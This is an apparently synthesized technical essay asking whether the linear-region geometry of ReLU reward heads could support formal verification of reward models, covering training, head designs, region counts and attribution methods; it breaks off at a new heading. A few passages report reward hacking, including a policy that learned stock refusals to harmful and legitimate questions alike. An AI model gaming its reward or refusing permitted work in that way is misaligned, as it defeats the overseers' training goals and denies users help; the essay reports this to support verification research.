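# Can the Polyhedral Structure of ReLU Reward Heads Support the Verification of Reward Models?

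## Reward models and the small network that produces the score

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score estimating how good people would find the response. Developers use it in place of human judges during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training that steers an already fluent language model towards answers people prefer. In most reward models, a large transformer called the backbone turns the text into a vector of a few thousand numbers, the hidden state. A small network on top, the reward head, turns that vector into the score.

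Some heads contain ReLU units, which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides its input space into many flat-sided pieces (polyhedra) and is linear on each one. Some programs use this geometry to prove statements about every input in a region at once. How much such proofs could help check a reward model depends on what the head does and which heads people build.

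### Learning a score from comparisons

The training data are pairs. Annotators, or another AI system standing in for them, read a prompt x with two responses and pick the better one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the usual training rule from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the chance that item i beats item j to pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into a function of the difference between two scores:

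P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training adjusts the network to make people's choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over the data, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one.

*INF Outcome Reward Model* (Yang, Qu and Tan, 2024) gives an example in which the model scores two solutions to a schoolbook problem about sharing 18 oranges among five people. The correct solution gets 4.97, and the incorrect one, which divides by four, gets 2.89. By the formula, the gap of 2.08 corresponds to an 89 percent chance that a judge prefers the correct solution.

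Only the difference between two responses' scores is meaningful. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding the same amount to all the scores for that prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 4.97 is therefore neither high nor low in itself, which is a problem for anyone who wants to prove that a reward stays below some limit.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes two common uses of a trained reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. PPO usually maximizes the score r(x, y) minus a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its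 starting point, because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text.

### Reward hacking, testing and proof

A policy can raise its score without writing better responses, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimization. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case from a comparison of designs for a reward model that judges answers about images. The simplest design, with a single output score, agreed with the labels on about 80 percent of validation pairs that differed clearly in quality. A 7-billion-parameter model trained against it ended up giving stock refusals to harmful and legitimate questions alike. When compared with the original model on helpfulness, the trained model won 14 percent of the time on one benchmark and 8 percent on another.

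The validation accuracy did not reveal this. A test set contains only responses that somebody happened to collect, whereas reinforcement learning searches for whatever scores highest. In the *Pragma-VL* training recipe, the policy writes 32 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, twice over, for a total of more than a million scored responses. If the score is badly wrong for some responses the policy can produce, a search of that size has a good chance of finding them.

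Formal verification checks a property over a whole set of inputs rather than a sample. The user writes a specification that precisely defines the set, which is usually infinite, and the property the output must satisfy for every input in it. For example, a specification might require that no vector in a certain box scores higher than a given reference answer. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that the property holds. It may instead find a counterexample, which is an input in the set that violates the property, or it may run out of time.

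The resulting guarantee covers the worst case, which suits a problem that comes from search. But the proof applies only to the specified property on the specified set of inputs, so a head can provably satisfy that property and still reward the wrong thing.

### From the head to the whole model

In symbols, the reward model is

r(x, y) = g(h(x, y)),

where h is the backbone, which maps text to a vector z of d numbers, and g is the head, which maps z to the score. The backbone normally ends with a normalization step that rescales the vector, and it is convenient to count that step as part of h. The question is then what follows about r from a proof about g.

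If a verifier proves that g(z) ≤ c for every z in some set Z, then r(x, y) ≤ c for every prompt and response whose hidden state lies in Z. This step requires no analysis of the backbone. However, the proof does not identify which texts have hidden states in Z, and Z may miss the responses that matter. A counterexample carries over to text less easily than a proof, because Z may also contain vectors that no text produces, and the verifier may find a very high score at one of them.

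The backbone also does most of the computation, and it remains complex even when the head is simple. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) studied two reward models with linear heads, which allow the score to be broken down exactly into contributions from each component of the transformer. Nadaf compared those contributions with the change in reward after swapping a component's activity between a good and a bad response. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, so a component's contribution did not indicate its causal effect on the reward.

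No published work appears to have verified the reward head of a language-model reward model. Researchers have verified other small ReLU networks, but how far their methods apply to reward heads depends partly on the shape of the heads used in practice.

### The heads people build

The usual head is a single linear layer. Lambert gives this design as the default, with code that applies the layer to the hidden state at the last real token of the text, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents it as standard. The head computes g(z) = w·z + b, where z is the hidden state and w has one weight for each coordinate of z. For Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in Nadaf's study, w has 4,096 weights. Because the same linear formula applies everywhere, the head has only one linear piece, which covers the whole space.

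A ReLU head puts a hidden layer in between:

g(z) = v·ReLU(Wz + b) + c

The generalizable reward model (GRM) of Yang, Ding and colleagues has this form with 1,024 ReLU units, although they also trained a variant with a linear head. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B has a hidden layer of 8,192 units, the same width as its hidden state. It ranked first on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, in December 2024.

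Alibaba's Qwen team built another wide head. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) describes the head of its reward model as two linear layers. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, loads Qwen reward models with code called *qwen2_rm*, which places a ReLU between the two layers. Without the ReLU, they would be equivalent to a single linear layer. A support question by vinf about Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, *vllm不支持Qwen2ForRewardModel*, links the report to this code because it quotes an error message containing the class name.

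These models all date from 2024 and are now outdated, though GRM is still used as a component. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) trains new heads on a frozen 3-billion-parameter GRM backbone.

A more recent ReLU head, from *Pragma-VL*, belongs to the model whose policy collapsed into refusals. Its hidden layer is the smallest of the group, with 256 units, but the head also includes RMSNorm, a nonlinear operation that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size. If the norm comes before the first linear layer, it can count as part of h and the rest of the head stays piecewise linear, but if it sits between the layers, g is no longer piecewise linear.

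In other designs, the ReLU network weights the scores instead of producing them. ArmoRM (2024) computes 19 scores with linear heads, and a small ReLU network uses the prompt to set the weights for combining them. Wang and colleagues (2026) keep this pattern, with linear heads and a router that has one hidden layer. Heads can also be much larger. *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026) puts small transformers on top of a language model to judge questions from peer reviewers. These heads reached average accuracies of 69 to 73 percent, compared with 62 to 67 percent for ordinary multilayer heads.

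*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed comparison of small heads. It tested different heads on a 7-billion-parameter model that scores text and images. The best result came from two layers with SiLU, t·σ(t), which is smooth and not piecewise linear.

| Layers | Activation | VL-Reward Bench, overall accuracy | MM-RLHF-Reward Bench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 71.2 | 87.1 |
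| 2 | none | 71.7 | 90.0 |
| 2 | Tanh | 74.8 | 90.1 |
| 2 | SiLU | 76.5 | 92.9 |
| 3 | SiLU | 71.4 | 90.6 |
| 4 | SiLU | 69.1 | 88.2 |
| 5 | SiLU | 73.5 | 88.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the single linear layer does worst, but four SiLU layers score lower on VL-Reward Bench. The two heads without an activation can represent exactly the same functions, yet they differ by 2.9 points on the second benchmark, so a gap of that size can evidently come from how training went. SiLU's lead over the single linear layer is larger, at 5.3 and 5.8 points, and harder to dismiss. The comparison doesn't include ReLU, so it cannot show what a builder would lose by choosing it.

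In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested ReLU in a reward model that judges text and images. The model's scoring head has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, and the model reads all the candidate responses together before scoring each one. Averaged over six benchmarks, SiLU scored 64.8, ReLU 64.0, a plain linear head 64.0 and Tanh 60.5. Replacing SiLU with ReLU, which makes the head exactly piecewise linear, therefore lowered the average score by 0.8 points, which may be noise. However, the linear head did as well as ReLU and is far easier to analyse, which weakens the case for using a ReLU head at all.

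### Scalar heads and written verdicts in 2026

Many newer reward models have no such head. A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that writes out its verdict, often after some reasoning. The baselines in *RightDiff* (November 2026) suggest that new work favors generative models. The four scalar baselines, including ArmoRM, are older, while five of the six generative ones date from 2026.

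Scalar models are still in use. *RRC* (August 2026) describes both scalar and generative models as common. It found that generative models rank responses much better, but that most of this advantage vanishes in reinforcement learning. Its explanation is that generative judges learn to compare responses, whereas reinforcement learning needs a score for each one, which a scalar model produces directly. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron-Cascade models with a 72-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry model, *Qwen2.5-CascadeRL-RM-72B*. *Z-Reward* (2026) treats scalar models as efficient to deploy but open to reward hacking, and its own method compresses a reasoning judge into a smaller model that scores directly.

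The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Lambert writes that judges tend to trail on reward benchmarks, but *RRC* found the opposite. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, states that generative models cope better with unfamiliar data. When Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds on the same data, the scalar model scored 75.6 to the strongest judge's 71.4 on one benchmark, but 70.0 to the judge's 76.8 on another, where it trailed most in safety and coding. The 4-billion-parameter scalar model in *You Only Judge Once* averaged 71.2, compared with 69.5 for GPT-5 acting as a judge.

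Over-optimization also occurs with reward models that write out their verdicts. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 on an independent scale, then fell to 501 as training continued.

None of these papers counts the reward models in actual use, but they suggest that scalar heads remain a normal choice for reinforcement learning and that most of those heads are linear, with ReLU heads a minority. Some judges are also close to linear heads. If a judge answers immediately with one of two tokens, A or B, the log-odds between them equal (u_A − u_B)·z, where z is the hidden state and u_A and u_B are the rows for those tokens in the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores. A reward equal to these log-odds is a linear function of the hidden state. A judge that reasons first has the same last step, but its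 hidden state also depends on the reasoning text it sampled, so the same prompt and response can produce different hidden states and different scores.

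## How a ReLU network divides its inputs into linear pieces

A linear head applies the same formula to every hidden state, while a ReLU head applies different linear formulas depending on which of its units are on. A unit is on when the number going into it is positive and off otherwise. A hidden state's activation pattern is the list of which units are on, and all the hidden states that share a pattern form a linear region.

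### A toy head with two inputs

Real heads take thousands of inputs, but a head with two is enough to show the geometry. Suppose x₁ measures how accurate a response is and x₂ how long it is, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = 2 ReLU(x₁) − 3 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) + 4 ReLU(x₂ − 0.8)

Unit 1 is on when x₁ > 0, unit 2 when x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, and unit 3 when x₂ > 0.8. A response with accuracy 0.9 and length 0.7 turns on units 1 and 2 but not unit 3, so its pattern is 110. For that pattern the last term is zero and the other two ReLUs change nothing, which leaves

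r = 2x₁ − 3(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) = −x₁ − 3x₂ + 4.5

This gives the response a reward of 1.5, and the same formula holds for every other input with pattern 110.

Three units allow 2³ = 8 patterns, but only seven occur in the plane. The eighth, 010, cannot occur. If units 1 and 3 are off, then x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0.8, so x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.8 and unit 2 must be off too. Inside the unit square, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, unit 1 is always on. (On the left edge x₁ is 0, and the unit outputs 0 whether we count it as on or off.) Only units 2 and 3 switch within the square, which leaves four patterns, all of which occur.

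| Pattern | Part of the unit square | Reward | Gradient | Share of the area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, x₂ ≤ 0.8 | 2x₁ | (2, 0) | 75.5% |
| 110 | x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, x₂ ≤ 0.8 | −x₁ − 3x₂ + 4.5 | (−1, −3) | 4.5% |
| 101 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, x₂ > 0.8 | 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.2 | (2, 4) | 12% |
| 111 | x₁ + x₂ > 1.5, x₂ > 0.8 | −x₁ + x₂ + 1.3 | (−1, 1) | 8% |

The gradient gives the change in reward per unit of each input. In the largest region, accuracy raises the reward and length has no effect. In regions 110 and 111, which together cover an eighth of the square, a more accurate response gets a lower reward.

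The formulas give the same value wherever two regions meet, so the reward never jumps at a border, although its slope changes. For example, all four regions touch at the point (0.7, 0.8), and each formula gives 1.4 there.

### The formula and the inequalities for one region

The same steps work for any head with one hidden layer, g(z) = v·ReLU(Wz + b) + c. Let wᵢ be row i of W, so that unit i receives the number wᵢ·z + bᵢ. Fix a pattern a, with aᵢ = 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, and let D be the matrix with these ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For every input with this pattern, ReLU(Wz + b) equals D(Wz + b), because D keeps the positive entries and replaces the rest with zero. Substituting gives

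g(z) = v·D(Wz + b) + c = (WᵀDv)·z + (v·Db + c)

This is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Its gradient WᵀDv is the sum of vᵢwᵢ over the units that are on. In the toy head the rows of W are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the output weights are 2, −3 and 4. Pattern 110 therefore has gradient 2(1, 0) − 3(1, 1) = (−1, −3), as in the table.

The region consists of the inputs that satisfy one inequality per unit:

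wᵢ·z + bᵢ > 0 if aᵢ = 1, and wᵢ·z + bᵢ ≤ 0 if aᵢ = 0

Each inequality keeps one side of a hyperplane, the flat surface (a line in two dimensions) where wᵢ·z + bᵢ = 0. The points on the chosen side of every hyperplane form a convex polyhedron, meaning that a straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) uses ≥ instead of > so that each region includes its whole boundary. Neighbouring regions then overlap at their borders, but their formulas agree there.

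The term "linear region" has other meanings. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) identifies six definitions in use. One of its example networks, with six units, has from three to seven regions depending on the definition. Some definitions depend on activation patterns and others only on the function the network computes. If the toy head's third output weight were 0 instead of 4, the line x₂ = 0.8 would still separate two patterns, but the reward formula would be the same on both sides. Grouping inputs by pattern suits verification because explicit inequalities describe the inputs that share a pattern.

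### More than one hidden layer

In a deeper network, the derivation runs through the layers in order. Let p⁽ˡ⁾ be the vector of numbers entering the units of layer l and q⁽ˡ⁾ the vector of their outputs, starting from q⁽⁰⁾ = z. For a fixed pattern, with one diagonal matrix D⁽ˡ⁾ per layer,

p⁽ˡ⁾ = W⁽ˡ⁾q⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾ and q⁽ˡ⁾ = D⁽ˡ⁾p⁽ˡ⁾

Each step applies an affine function to the result of the previous one, so each p⁽ˡ⁾ is an affine function of the original input z. The entries of p⁽ˡ⁾ must be positive for units that are on and zero or negative for units that are off. This again gives one linear inequality per unit, so the region is still a convex polyhedron.

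Unlike a first-layer unit's boundary, a later unit's boundary can bend. Suppose a second layer contains a unit that receives r − 1, and so turns on when the toy reward exceeds 1. In region 100 the reward is 2x₁, so the boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0.5. In region 101 the boundary is the line 2x₁ + 4x₂ = 4.2, which runs from (0.5, 0.8) to (0.1, 1). The reward is above 1 everywhere in the other two regions, so the boundary doesn't enter them. The new unit splits two of the four regions, making six in total. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such a boundary a bent hyperplane and show that it can bend only where it meets the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

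### How many regions a head can have

For one hidden layer, the number of regions follows from adding the hyperplanes one at a time. A line drawn across a plane that already holds k lines will normally cross each of them at a separate point. These crossings cut the new line into k + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. The count therefore goes 1, 2, 4, 7. In d dimensions the new hyperplane is a space of d − 1 dimensions, which the earlier hyperplanes cut into pieces in the same way, so

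R(k + 1, d) = R(k, d) + R(k, d − 1)

The solution for n hyperplanes is

R(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For the toy head this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, credit the formula to Zaslavsky's work of 1975. It gives the maximum, which hyperplanes reach when they are in general position, meaning that a slight shift would not change the count. Randomly chosen hyperplanes are in general position with probability one.

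When n ≤ d, the sum includes every C(n, i) and equals 2ⁿ, so every pattern occurs. This can also be shown directly. If the rows of W are linearly independent, as they generically are when n ≤ d, then Wz + b = s has a solution z for every vector s, so any pattern can be produced by choosing the signs of s.

A reward head's hidden layer is usually no wider than the hidden state it takes as input, so every combination of active and inactive units can occur. A head with 1,024 units, like the one in GRM, on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can have 2¹⁰²⁴ regions, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. Even the 256 units in *Pragma-VL*'s hidden layer allow about 10⁷⁷. If the rows of the hidden layer's weight matrix are linearly independent and no output weight is zero, each region has a different gradient, so a 1,024-unit head has 2¹⁰²⁴ distinct gradients.

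Restricting the inputs to a smaller set may or may not reduce the number of regions. When the rows of the weight matrix are linearly independent, some hidden states make the inputs to all 1,024 units zero, and every activation pattern occurs arbitrarily close to each of these states. A box elsewhere might lie entirely inside one region. In verification, a unit is called unstable if it is on for some inputs in the box and off for others. A box with k unstable units meets at most 2ᵏ regions.

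The count is also smaller if W has low rank, meaning its rows span only a few dimensions. Serra and colleagues prove that the rank of W can replace d in the formula. A 1,024-unit head whose weight matrix had rank 2 would have at most 524,801 regions. At rank 10, the limit is about 3 × 10²³.

### What studies of trained networks have counted

Hanin and Rolnick compare trained networks with the worst case for deep networks, so the title of their paper does not imply that trained networks avoid these numbers. Huchette and colleagues describe a network with one input and four units per layer whose output zigzags between 0 and 1. Each layer multiplies the number of zigzags by four, so ten layers produce over a million linear pieces from 40 units.

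Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for random weights and an input dimension d no larger than the number of units n, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most (Tn)ᵈ / d!. The constant T depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases, and the bound has no separate term for depth. The theorem does not rule out T growing during training, so they also counted regions in trained networks. They trained a network with three layers of 32 units to recognize handwritten digits, then followed straight lines through its input space. On average, the lines crossed close to the predicted 96 regions, one per unit. Another network of this shape memorized random labels for points in a plane. It began with about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and training changed that number by at most a small constant factor.

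These counts are tiny compared with 2⁹⁶, but counts along lines and planes don't measure how many regions the whole space contains. A straight line crosses each hyperplane at most once, so it meets at most n + 1 regions of a network with one hidden layer of n units. A plane meets at most 1 + n + C(n, 2). For a 1,024-unit head, these limits are 1,025 and 524,801, even if the full space contains 2¹⁰²⁴ regions. Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2ⁿ when there are fewer units than inputs. Their result is good evidence that depth adds few regions in practice, but it is no reason to expect few regions in a wide, shallow reward head.

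Recent work still counts regions along lines. For example, *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts them exactly on 200 random lines per run, in networks of 160 to 384 units.

Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, counted every region in the input space, which is feasible with only a few inputs. They trained small networks to separate three clusters of artificial data points. The table gives their averages for networks with five inputs, next to the formula's value for a single layer with the same number of units.

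| Hidden layers of 16 units | Total units, n | Regions counted | Formula for one layer of n units | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6,885 | 6,885 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 32 | 269,000 | 242,825 | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| 3 | 48 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 4 | 64 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

The counts are fairly close to the single-layer formula, which supports Hanin and Rolnick's claim about depth in more than two dimensions. The counts are far below 2ⁿ because the networks have only five inputs.

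*Parallel Algorithms for Exact Enumeration of Deep Neural Network Activation Regions* (Drammis, Berwick and colleagues, 2024) studies the networks most similar to a reward head. These networks take 784-pixel images as input and have fewer first-layer units than pixels. The paper reports that the first layer's hyperplanes often intersect within the range of possible images, which brings the number of first-layer regions close to the full 2ⁿ. Training did not remove the exponential growth in that setting. None of these studies examined a reward head, so the number of regions a trained one has within a realistic set of hidden states remains unmeasured.

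### How programs list the regions

The simplest method is to try every pattern. For each one, a program writes down the inequalities and uses linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a linear function under linear constraints, to check whether any input satisfies them. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (Joyce and Verschelde, 2025) gives a procedure that builds the region for any pattern, including in networks where some connections bypass a layer. Trying all 2ⁿ patterns wastes computation if few of them occur but is reasonable when most do, which is why Drammis and colleagues do it for the first layer.

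Incremental methods avoid many of the empty patterns by adding one unit at a time, finding which existing regions its boundary cuts, and splitting those in two. Hanin and Rolnick used this approach for their lines and planes, where the boundary cuts a region if and only if the unit's input is positive at some of the region's corners and negative at others. Drammis and colleagues instead use linear programs for the deeper layers and divide the work among many processors.

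Other programs move from region to neighbouring region. Gaines and Bi start from the pattern of any input and test whether each unit's hyperplane forms a face of the current region. The test loosens that unit's inequality slightly and checks how far past the old limit an input could then go. In the toy head, pattern 000 requires x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0.8 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5. If the last limit is raised to 2.5, the largest possible sum is still 0.8, so this inequality does not bound the region and there is no neighbour on the other side. Loosening x₂ ≤ 0.8 lets x₂ go higher, so switching on unit 3 leads to a neighbouring region, 001. The program adds each new neighbour to a queue and continues until the queue is empty.

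*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) uses a similar walk to analyse neural networks that control machines. If the program stops early, the regions it has already found are still usable, whereas methods that work layer by layer have no finished regions until the end. The paper's largest example, a system that steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images, has about 250,000 regions.

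Serra and colleagues obtained the first exact counts of linear pieces with a different method, mixed-integer programming, which adds variables restricted to 0 or 1 to a linear program. They used one of these variables to represent whether each unit was on or off, and a solver listed every feasible combination. Their networks had 22 hidden units in two layers.

Later programs have gone further, but the number of regions still limits them. Drammis and colleagues report running theirs on larger networks than any in earlier work on listing regions, and they found parallel processing critical for anything beyond toy examples. Gaines and Bi stopped at 8 million regions, with the list still incomplete, for networks with 128 units and eight or ten inputs. Running time grows at least in proportion to the number of regions, and even counting them is intractable in general. In a 1,024-unit head with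 independent rows, switching any one unit on or off leads to a real neighbouring region, so a complete walk would have to visit all 2¹⁰²⁴ regions.

Finding only some of the regions takes much less computation. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) traces a straight segment between two inputs by repeatedly computing the distance to the nearest boundary and stepping across it. In the toy head, the segment from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.9) starts in region 100, enters 110 at (0.75, 0.75) and enters 111 at (0.8, 0.8). The reward climbs to 1.5, drops to 1.3 and then stays level. For a head with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the trace takes at most 1,024 steps.

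Running the head once on an input gives the pattern, and the inequalities follow from the weights. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) uses this to work only with regions that contain data, without listing the others. The roughly one million responses scored in the *Pragma-VL* recipe can occupy at most about one million of the 10⁷⁷ regions that 256 units allow. A proof about every hidden state in a set must also cover the regions that no response has reached, so verifiers bound the reward over many regions at once.

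## Using the linear pieces to explain what a network does

Explaining a score usually means dividing it, or a change in it, among the inputs. Inside one linear region, this division can be calculated exactly. For a response with accuracy x₁ = 0.9 and length x₂ = 0.7, the toy head's score is −x₁ − 3x₂ + 4.5. Accuracy contributes −0.9, length −2.1 and the constant 4.5, which add up to 1.5.

General-purpose attribution methods use only a network's inputs and outputs. LIME, for example, perturbs an input many times, records the outputs and fits a linear model to them. If the perturbations cross into other regions, the fitted coefficients mix the formulas of several regions. The toy reward's slope for accuracy averages about +1.6 over the whole unit square but is −1 at this response. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues, 2020) criticizes LIME and a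 related method, SHAP, for giving inexact results that vary with the perturbations.

Even with an exact formula, there is more than one way to divide a score among the inputs. If length were measured from 0.5 instead of 0, its share of the reward would be −0.6 instead of −2.1, and the constant would absorb the difference. Comparing two responses in the same region avoids this problem because the constant cancels, leaving the difference in reward equal to the gradient times the difference in inputs. This suits reward models, where only differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful.

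If the two responses lie in different regions, we can add up each input's contributions along the straight line between them. The toy reward rises by 0.9 from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.9), with accuracy contributing +0.95 and length −0.05. Integrated gradients, another common attribution method, usually approximates this sum by sampling points on the line. If we know the regions, we can compute the sum exactly, although a different path could split the 0.9 differently between accuracy and length.

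### Extracting the local models, and grouping them

Sudjianto and colleagues built a program, Aletheia, that computes the local model for every activation pattern found in the training data. They applied it to a network with four layers of 40 units, trained on credit data from 9,871 applicants. The roughly 7,900 applicants in the training set produced 7,423 local models, nearly one each. Of the regions, 98.2 percent contained either a single applicant or only applicants with the same outcome.

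The program merges the 7,423 formulas because there are too many to read. It clusters models that have similar coefficients and nearby regions, absorbs small clusters into large ones and fits a new linear model to each cluster's data. On the credit data, this left a single logistic regression. A smaller network, with two layers of five units, predicted mortgage defaults using 62 regions, which merging reduced to three. The merged version predicted slightly better on test data, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter) of 0.839 against 0.832. But the new models are fitted to the recorded outcomes, not to the network's outputs, so they show that a simpler model would have been enough but don't explain the network.

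Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues stayed closer to the original networks in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020). In their networks for recognizing handwritten digits, fewer than 1 percent of images shared a local formula with another image. They clustered the formulas for each of the ten outputs and replaced each test image's formulas with the nearest cluster centers. The table gives the resulting test accuracy in percent.

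| Formulas kept per output | One hidden layer, 128 units | Small convolutional network | Inception-v3 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all (original network) | 96.0 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| 10,000 | 95.5 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 93.8 |
| 100 | 94.3 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 84.6 |
| 10 | 92.3 | 86.4 | 96.6 | 81.7 |
| 1 | 86.8 | 67.7 | 9.7 | 14.3 |

The network with one hidden layer is the closest of the four to a reward head. It keeps most of its accuracy with a single formula per digit, so much of the variety among its regions is redundant for this task. However, the procedure still runs the original network on each image to find the nearest center, so ten formulas per digit do not replace the network.

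The more recent *REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) trains a student network with one wide hidden layer to imitate a deep one, clusters the student's activation patterns and fits a linear model to each cluster. These linear models are less accurate than the deep network, by an amount that varies with the dataset. On hourly bicycle rentals, their root-mean-square error was 142, compared with 89 for the deep network and 203 for a single linear model. On house prices, the error was 0.608 even with 150 clusters, compared with 0.515 for the deep network. More clusters can fit the data more closely, but each has fewer examples, and a small change in the input is more likely to move it into another cluster. On the bicycle data, ten clusters gave the lowest error.

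A reward head with one hidden layer would not need the student, since its own patterns could be clustered directly. Grouping would still lose the exactness that made regions attractive. The grouped model would only approximate the head, so a statement about the model may not be true of the head.

### Regions as units of analysis

Individual units in a network often respond to unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of units. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) proposes groups of neighbouring regions as the unit of analysis instead, because the effect of a direction can change with its scale. Multiplying a hidden vector by a constant may switch later units on or off and change the predicted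 class.

They tested three predictions, using InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2:

- **Groups of nearby regions should each have one meaning.** Most clusters of hidden vectors did, including clusters for DNA strings and for particular emotional states. Clustering only the on/off patterns also worked. But many directions that a standard method extracted from the same data had a single meaning too, so the result does not favor regions over directions.
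- **Boundaries should be denser between images of different classes.** They were, after adjusting for distance. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew in later layers and was absent in an untrained network.
- **Scaling a hidden vector should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense.** This held only in part. Boundaries were densest about halfway back towards zero, yet scaling vectors up also changed the class, in places with few boundaries.

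Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach was worth its added complexity. It had not produced a description of a network in parts that a person could understand one at a time. GPT-2 also uses a smooth activation instead of ReLU, so the boundaries between its regions are blurred, while those in a ReLU head are exact.

Their argument that nearby regions behave alike can be made precise for a head with one hidden layer. Crossing unit i's boundary changes the gradient by exactly vᵢwᵢ, the unit's output weight times its row of input weights. If that vector is short, the head behaves almost identically in the two regions and listing them separately adds almost no information, but if it is long, the head can behave very differently in them. In the toy head, switching on unit 2 changes the gradient from (2, 0) to (−1, −3). An analyst could compute the length of vᵢwᵢ for all 1,024 units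 of a head like GRM's and see which boundaries matter, without listing any regions.

### Explaining a decision with inequalities

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the region's inequalities as the explanation. They consider networks that control autonomous systems by choosing the action with the highest output. To explain a choice, their algorithm takes the inequalities for the input's region, adds the condition that the chosen action scores highest, and uses linear programs to remove every inequality that the others imply.

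A reward head doesn't choose actions, but the same method can explain why a reward exceeds a threshold. Take the response at (0.9, 0.7), which scores above 1.4. Its region requires x₁ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.8, and within that region the reward is above 1.4 when x₁ + 3x₂ < 3.1. Subtracting x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 from x₁ + 3x₂ < 3.1 gives x₂ < 0.8, and x₁ > 0.7 follows. The conditions x₁ > 0 and x₂ ≤ 0.8 are therefore redundant, and the explanation reduces to x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 and x₁ + 3x₂ < 3.1.

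Every input that meets both conditions scores above 1.4, but it is less convincing to call the conditions causes. The first condition switches on unit 2, which lowers the reward. It is part of the answer because it determines which formula applies, and responses on the other side of that boundary can also score above 1.4.

To answer "why not that action?", the algorithm first looks for an input in the same region that would produce the alternative. If there is none, it searches regions whose patterns differ in one unit, then in two, and so on. It returns the inequalities that separate the first region containing such an input from the starting region. In the toy head, the response (0.6, 0.95) scores 1.65. No response in its region scores above 1.9, but some do once unit 3 is off, so the answer to "why not above 1.9?" is that length exceeds 0.8. Shortening the response to 0.8 would not be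 enough, because a score above 1.9 in the new region requires a length below 0.55 and an accuracy above 0.95.

Unlike PICE, an earlier exact method, this search doesn't list every region in advance, but it can still become very large. A head with 1,024 units has 1,024 patterns at distance one, 523,776 at distance two and about 178 million at distance three, and each needs at least one linear program. Woods and colleagues give the worst case as 2ⁿ for n units but expect the search to stop much sooner in practice. They released code but reported no experiments on trained networks, and they acknowledge that long lists of inequalities may not satisfy users.

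### Reading a linear reward head as one direction

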